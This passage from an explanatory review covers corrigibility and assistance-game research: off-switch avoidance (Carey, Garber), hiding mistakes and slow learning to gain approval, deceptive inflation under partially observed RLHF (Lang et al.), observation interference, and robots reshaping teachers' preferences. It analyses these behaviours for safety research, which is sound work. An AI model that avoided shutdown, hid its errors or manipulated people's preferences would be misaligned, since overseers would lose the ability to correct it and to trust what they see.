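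Milli and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations. A robot whose model lacked relevant features was less obedient than it should have been, and could do worse than a blindly obedient one. A robot whose model had irrelevant extra features was more obedient than one with the right model, and still did better than a blindly obedient one. So they recommend giving the robot too many features rather than too few.

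They also compare ways of estimating what the person wants. The theoretically best robot combines the orders with its initial belief, while another ignores that belief and uses whatever weights make the orders most probable. The second robot always follows the first order if any weights would make that order the best choice. Having the wrong β doesn't change its actions either, because β only rescales its weights. The simpler estimate is therefore safer in these respects.

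Milli and colleagues have the robot check for missing features by obeying the first ten orders and testing whether it could have explained each one separately. If it often couldn't, it keeps obeying. Suppose the teacher wants the fork one inch from the plate, but the robot's rewards can only rise or fall steadily with distance. No weights make one inch better than both zero and two, so the check would catch the problem. It would not catch the omission of the children, because either kind of plate is the best choice for some weights. In simulations, the check improved the robot's results when features were missing and did no harm when the features were right.

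Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, considers a robot that has the wrong reward function because of a programming error. (CIRL stands for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning.) The robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. In a tenth of cases, a sign error makes it calculate that the risky action is worth 2 or 54, so it takes that action whatever the person orders. It therefore loses 50 in 5 per cent of games, an average loss of 2.5 per game. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the game has a negative expected value.

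Adding an off switch doesn't help. If ordered to shut down, the faulty robot could conclude only that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. Shutting down is worth 0, so the robot carries on in both cases. Carey adds that a wrong initial belief could cause the same problem.

The obvious reply is that the robot should allow for errors in its own reward function. Suppose it gives a sign error a probability of 1 per cent, and people order a shutdown by accident half a per cent of the time. After a shutdown order, it would give a loss of 50 a probability of about one half. Carrying on would be worth about −11, so it would stop. Carey answers that designers would have to make the robot uncertain about everything that might matter, which isn't practical. The sign error was easy to add to this example because we already knew about it.

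Carey also considers a robot with a hard-coded rule to obey shutdown orders. The person can then order the safe action and switch the robot off if it does something else, which gives an expected value of 0.9. But if the faulty robot can take a route that avoids the switch, it will. Giving it a large reward for shutting down makes it shut down even when it is working properly. Compensating it for exactly what it would lose by shutting down works if avoiding the switch leaves it worse off, but fails if doing so benefits it even slightly.

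Carey therefore wants a small shutdown module that programmers can verify separately and that works even if the rest of the system is wrong. The robot must also have no reason to remove it. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes ranking several rewards, so that the robot considers the task only after meeting the safety requirements. The paper proves that no single reward can meet all five standard conditions for accepting correction in every member of a class of POMDPs where the robot can shut itself down or permanently replace its rewards with a higher constant. The proof doesn't rule out a single reward that works for a particular robot in one kitchen.

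The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate over whether it is desirable that such robots shut down only when they take the order as evidence that stopping is better. Both sides are reasonable, because they make different assumptions about the model. Milli and colleagues recommend that robots err on the side of obedience for now. Obedience is also safer for a robot that handles soup, since the teacher can pour the soup away later.

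### When the robot knows something the person doesn't

*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) gives conditions under which a robot in an assistance game will never carry on when a vigilant person would have stopped it. One condition is that the robot knows what the person can see. The original off-switch game also assumes that the person knows everything the robot knows. Garber and colleagues drop this assumption and find that even a robot helping a perfectly rational person should sometimes avoid being switched off.

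In their main example, a person wants to delete some files. The person knows whether their computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and an AI assistant knows whether the code it has obtained is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely. The table shows what running the code is worth in each case.

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
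| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always waits for permission, the person should refuse on version 1.0, where the code is worth −1 on average, and agree on version 2.0, where it is worth 2. This gives an average of 1. If the assistant instead runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern, the average rises to 1.75, the highest the two can reach without talking to each other. But the assistant then runs legacy code on version 2.0, which the person would have refused if they had known it was legacy code.

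Garber and colleagues prove that if the person knows everything the assistant knows, the assistant can always wait without reducing the payoff. If the assistant knows everything the person knows, it never needs to wait. Between these extremes, giving the person more information can make the assistant wait less often. In a second example with three versions of the operating system, the assistant always waits if the person sees only the first digit of the version number. If the person sees the whole number, the assistant runs one of the two types of code without asking. The average payoff rises from 1 to 1.33 because the person and the assistant can now run the code in every case except the one where it does serious damage.

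Communication can solve the problem if the assistant can pass on everything it knows. In the first example, it could then always wait, and the average would be 2. But partial communication can make things worse. Garber and colleagues construct games in which allowing a single extra message makes an assistant that always waited hardly ever wait.

These proofs cover single-round games with free feedback and a shared payoff, and Garber and colleagues leave open how often such cases arise in practice. The assistant avoids the switch only to get the person a better result, so this matters little unless the payoff omits something the person cares about. Garber and colleagues note that the payoff may do so. The person then loses the chance to object to exactly the actions that the payoff gets wrong.

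### Hiding mistakes

A robot can avoid correction without touching a switch if the teacher doesn't find out that anything is wrong. Cederborg and Oudeyer noted in 2014 that a learner trying to maximise approval may do better by hiding a mistake, even though showing it would get a more accurate evaluation. They add that such a learner may have a reason to learn slowly. If teachers mostly praise, and stop once the robot has mastered a task, the robot gets more praise by taking longer to learn it.

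Treating approval as evidence removes this incentive if the robot's model is right. Suppose a robot chips a plate and doesn't know whether the teacher minds. If the teacher can see the chip, they press the approval button with probability 0.6 if they don't mind and 0.1 if they do. If the robot hides the chip by putting the plate at the bottom of the stack, they press with probability 0.6 either way. A press then gives the robot no information about whether the teacher minds chips, so the robot gains nothing by getting one. A robot with a correct model can't expect to shift its own belief in a chosen direction, because its belief after a signal, averaged over the possible signals, equals its belief before the signal.

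If the robot doesn't account for what the teacher can see, each press counts as 6 to 1 evidence that chips don't matter. After three presses for stacks with a hidden chip, the odds are 216 to 1. The robot had no incentive to mislead the teacher, but it has reached a false conclusion and will go on serving chipped plates.

### Feedback from people who see only part of what happened

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which companies use to train language models, usually makes the same error. People compare pairs of results, a system learns a reward that explains their choices, and training maximises that reward. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) study what happens when people see only part of what the system did. The people in their model make Boltzmann choices based on what they believe happened, but the learning method assumes they saw everything,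 so training rewards whatever looks best to them.

Their example is a software assistant that can hide error messages when an installation fails. In the kitchen, suppose a chipped plate is worth −5, and the effort wasted on hiding the chip reduces the value by another 1. A teacher who sees nothing wrong thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of a hidden chip, so the washing-up looks worth 0.1 × (−6) = −0.6.

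| What the robot does | True value | How it looks |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves a chipped plate in view | −5 | −5 |
| Hides a chipped plate | −6 | −0.6 |
| Chips nothing | 0 | −0.6 |
| Chips nothing and shows the teacher every plate | −0.3 | −0.3 |

Training would teach this robot to hide its chips, which Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation, and to waste time showing off undamaged plates, which they call overjustification. They prove that if what people see depends only on what happened, with no randomness, any policy that looks best without being best involves at least one of these problems. The proof applies to what training rewards with unlimited comparisons, so it doesn't show how quickly a real system would learn to hide things.

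The problem would disappear if the teacher knew exactly how the robot behaved and reasoned perfectly about it, but Lang and colleagues consider this unrealistic. The learning method could instead take into account what people see and believe. In the table, "nothing wrong" looks worth −0.6, which is 0.9 times the value of undamaged plates plus 0.1 times the value of a hidden chip. If the robot learns from other comparisons that undamaged plates are worth 0, it can work out that a hidden chip is worth −6. Lang and colleagues show that this sometimes recovers the true values, up to a constant that makes no difference. In other cases, several sets of values fit all the feedback, and choosing the wrong one can lead to very bad decisions. The method also requires a model of what people believe, and this part of the human model can be wrong too.

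### Interfering to help

An assistance game gives the robot a reason to reveal its errors. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that installs software on a computer with logging turned off. The installation works half the time. Running an experiment afterwards is worth 1 if the installation worked and −2 if it failed, so a person who can't tell which happened should do nothing, which is worth 0. With a log, the person can wait for a success before running the experiment, which is worth 0.5 on average, so the best assistant turns logging on.

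But Emmons and colleagues also prove that an assistant with exactly the same goals as a person may sometimes have to interfere with what that person sees. They define interference as choosing an action that gives the person less information than another action with the same effect on the world. They find three reasons for such interference.

The assistant may know something it can't say. In an example from Emmons and colleagues, it removes incompatible versions of a program from a list so that the person picks one that works. A robot could do the same with glasses. If only two of the five glasses on a shelf are free of hairline cracks, and the person can't see the cracks, they will pick a sound one 40 per cent of the time. If the robot puts the cracked ones away first, they will always pick a sound one. Someone who knows that the robot does this can infer that the remaining glasses are sound,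 so the robot's policy as a whole gives them more information. Emmons and colleagues prove that there is always a best joint plan without interference when the policy is judged as a whole. If the robot can tell people about the cracks, it doesn't need to hide any glasses.

The assistant may also want to find out what the person prefers. Someone choosing between two computers with similar processors may not reveal whether they prefer one built for graphics. The assistant can learn this by making one of the two look like a graphics machine. This is closer to trickery, because it changes what the person thinks they are choosing. The assistant would have no reason to do this if they could tell each other what they know.

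The last reason is that people make mistakes. Suppose one of two settings is better, by either 1 or 7 with equal probability, and the assistant can show the person a full manual or a summary. Both identify the better setting, but only the manual gives the size of the advantage, so a person who reads the summary expects an advantage of 4. At β = 1, the person does slightly better with the summary (3.93) than with the manual (3.86). This is because the Boltzmann rule makes people careless when they know that little is at stake, and someone who reads only the summary doesn't know when that is the case. The result therefore depends heavily on a rule that describes real people only roughly. The calculation also leaves out the loss to a person who wanted to know how much the setting mattered.

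Emmons and colleagues avoid calling any of this deception, because a person who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate beliefs. Most people wouldn't know a household robot's policy in that sense, so they might keep looking for the missing glasses.

In their simulated game, each product has one quality that only the person sees and another that only the assistant may see, and its value is the sum of the two. The assistant can hide products before the person chooses. This passes on the assistant's information but discards the person's, and the assistant had more reason to interfere when it had more private information. The simplest case, with two products and qualities spread evenly between 0 and 1, shows why. A person who picks the product with the better visible quality gets 1.17 on average. If the assistant knows both hidden qualities and always hides the product with the lower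 one, the person also gets 1.17. If it knows only one hidden quality and always hides the product it expects to be worse, the person gets 1.125. A person who sometimes picks the product with the worse visible quality gets less than 1.17 without the assistant's help, so the assistant has more reason to hide a product.

Emmons and colleagues cite 2024 experiments by Wen and others and by Williams and others in which optimising language models for human feedback taught them to mislead people. Lang and colleagues mention an earlier case in which people giving feedback misread the movements of a simulated robot hand. These systems were trained to get approval, so the results support the warning about maximising it, but they don't show what a robot would do if it treated approval as evidence and took into account what people could see.

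### Changing what the teacher wants

The robot may also change what the teacher wants. If it always lays the table with forks, the teacher may get used to them and stop asking for spoons. Emmons and colleagues exclude this from the assistance games they study by assuming that the person's preferences stay fixed. Lang and colleagues make the same assumption, though they mention work by Kausik and others in which a person's choices depend on a hidden, mood-like state that changes over time.

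Without this assumption, a robot that treats signals as evidence can have a reason to influence people. Suppose the teacher is equally likely to want forks or spoons. The robot can ask, but its speech recognition is right only 80 per cent of the time, so after the answer its belief has an entropy of 0.72 bits. If it instead serves only forks for a month, there is a 90 per cent chance that the teacher will want forks by the end, whatever they wanted at first. Its belief about what they want by then has an entropy of 0.47 bits. A robot that minimises entropy, like Woodward and Wood's, would therefore serve only forks if it looked far enough ahead. Its belief would be accurate because it had made the teacher easier to predict.

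If we replace entropy with the value of the result, someone still has to decide which preferences count. Suppose a teacher enjoys cooking and values it at 3 a month, but values having the robot cook at only 1. If the robot takes over anyway, after the first month the teacher comes to value its cooking at 4 a month.

| Preferences that count over a year | Teacher cooks | Robot takes over |
|---|---|---|
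| Those the teacher had at the start | 36 | 12 |
| Those the teacher has each month | 36 | 45 |
| Those the teacher has at the end | 36 | 48 |

The robot should take over by the second and third standards but not by the first. Judging the robot by the teacher's original preferences protects their cooking, but it would also count against a robot that got someone to enjoy vegetables they used to dislike. Cederborg and Oudeyer's informed preferences offer a partial answer. The robot could ask whether the teacher would agree to the year if they knew in advance how it would change them. But even with all the facts, someone who still enjoys cooking might refuse, while the person they would become might be glad of the change.
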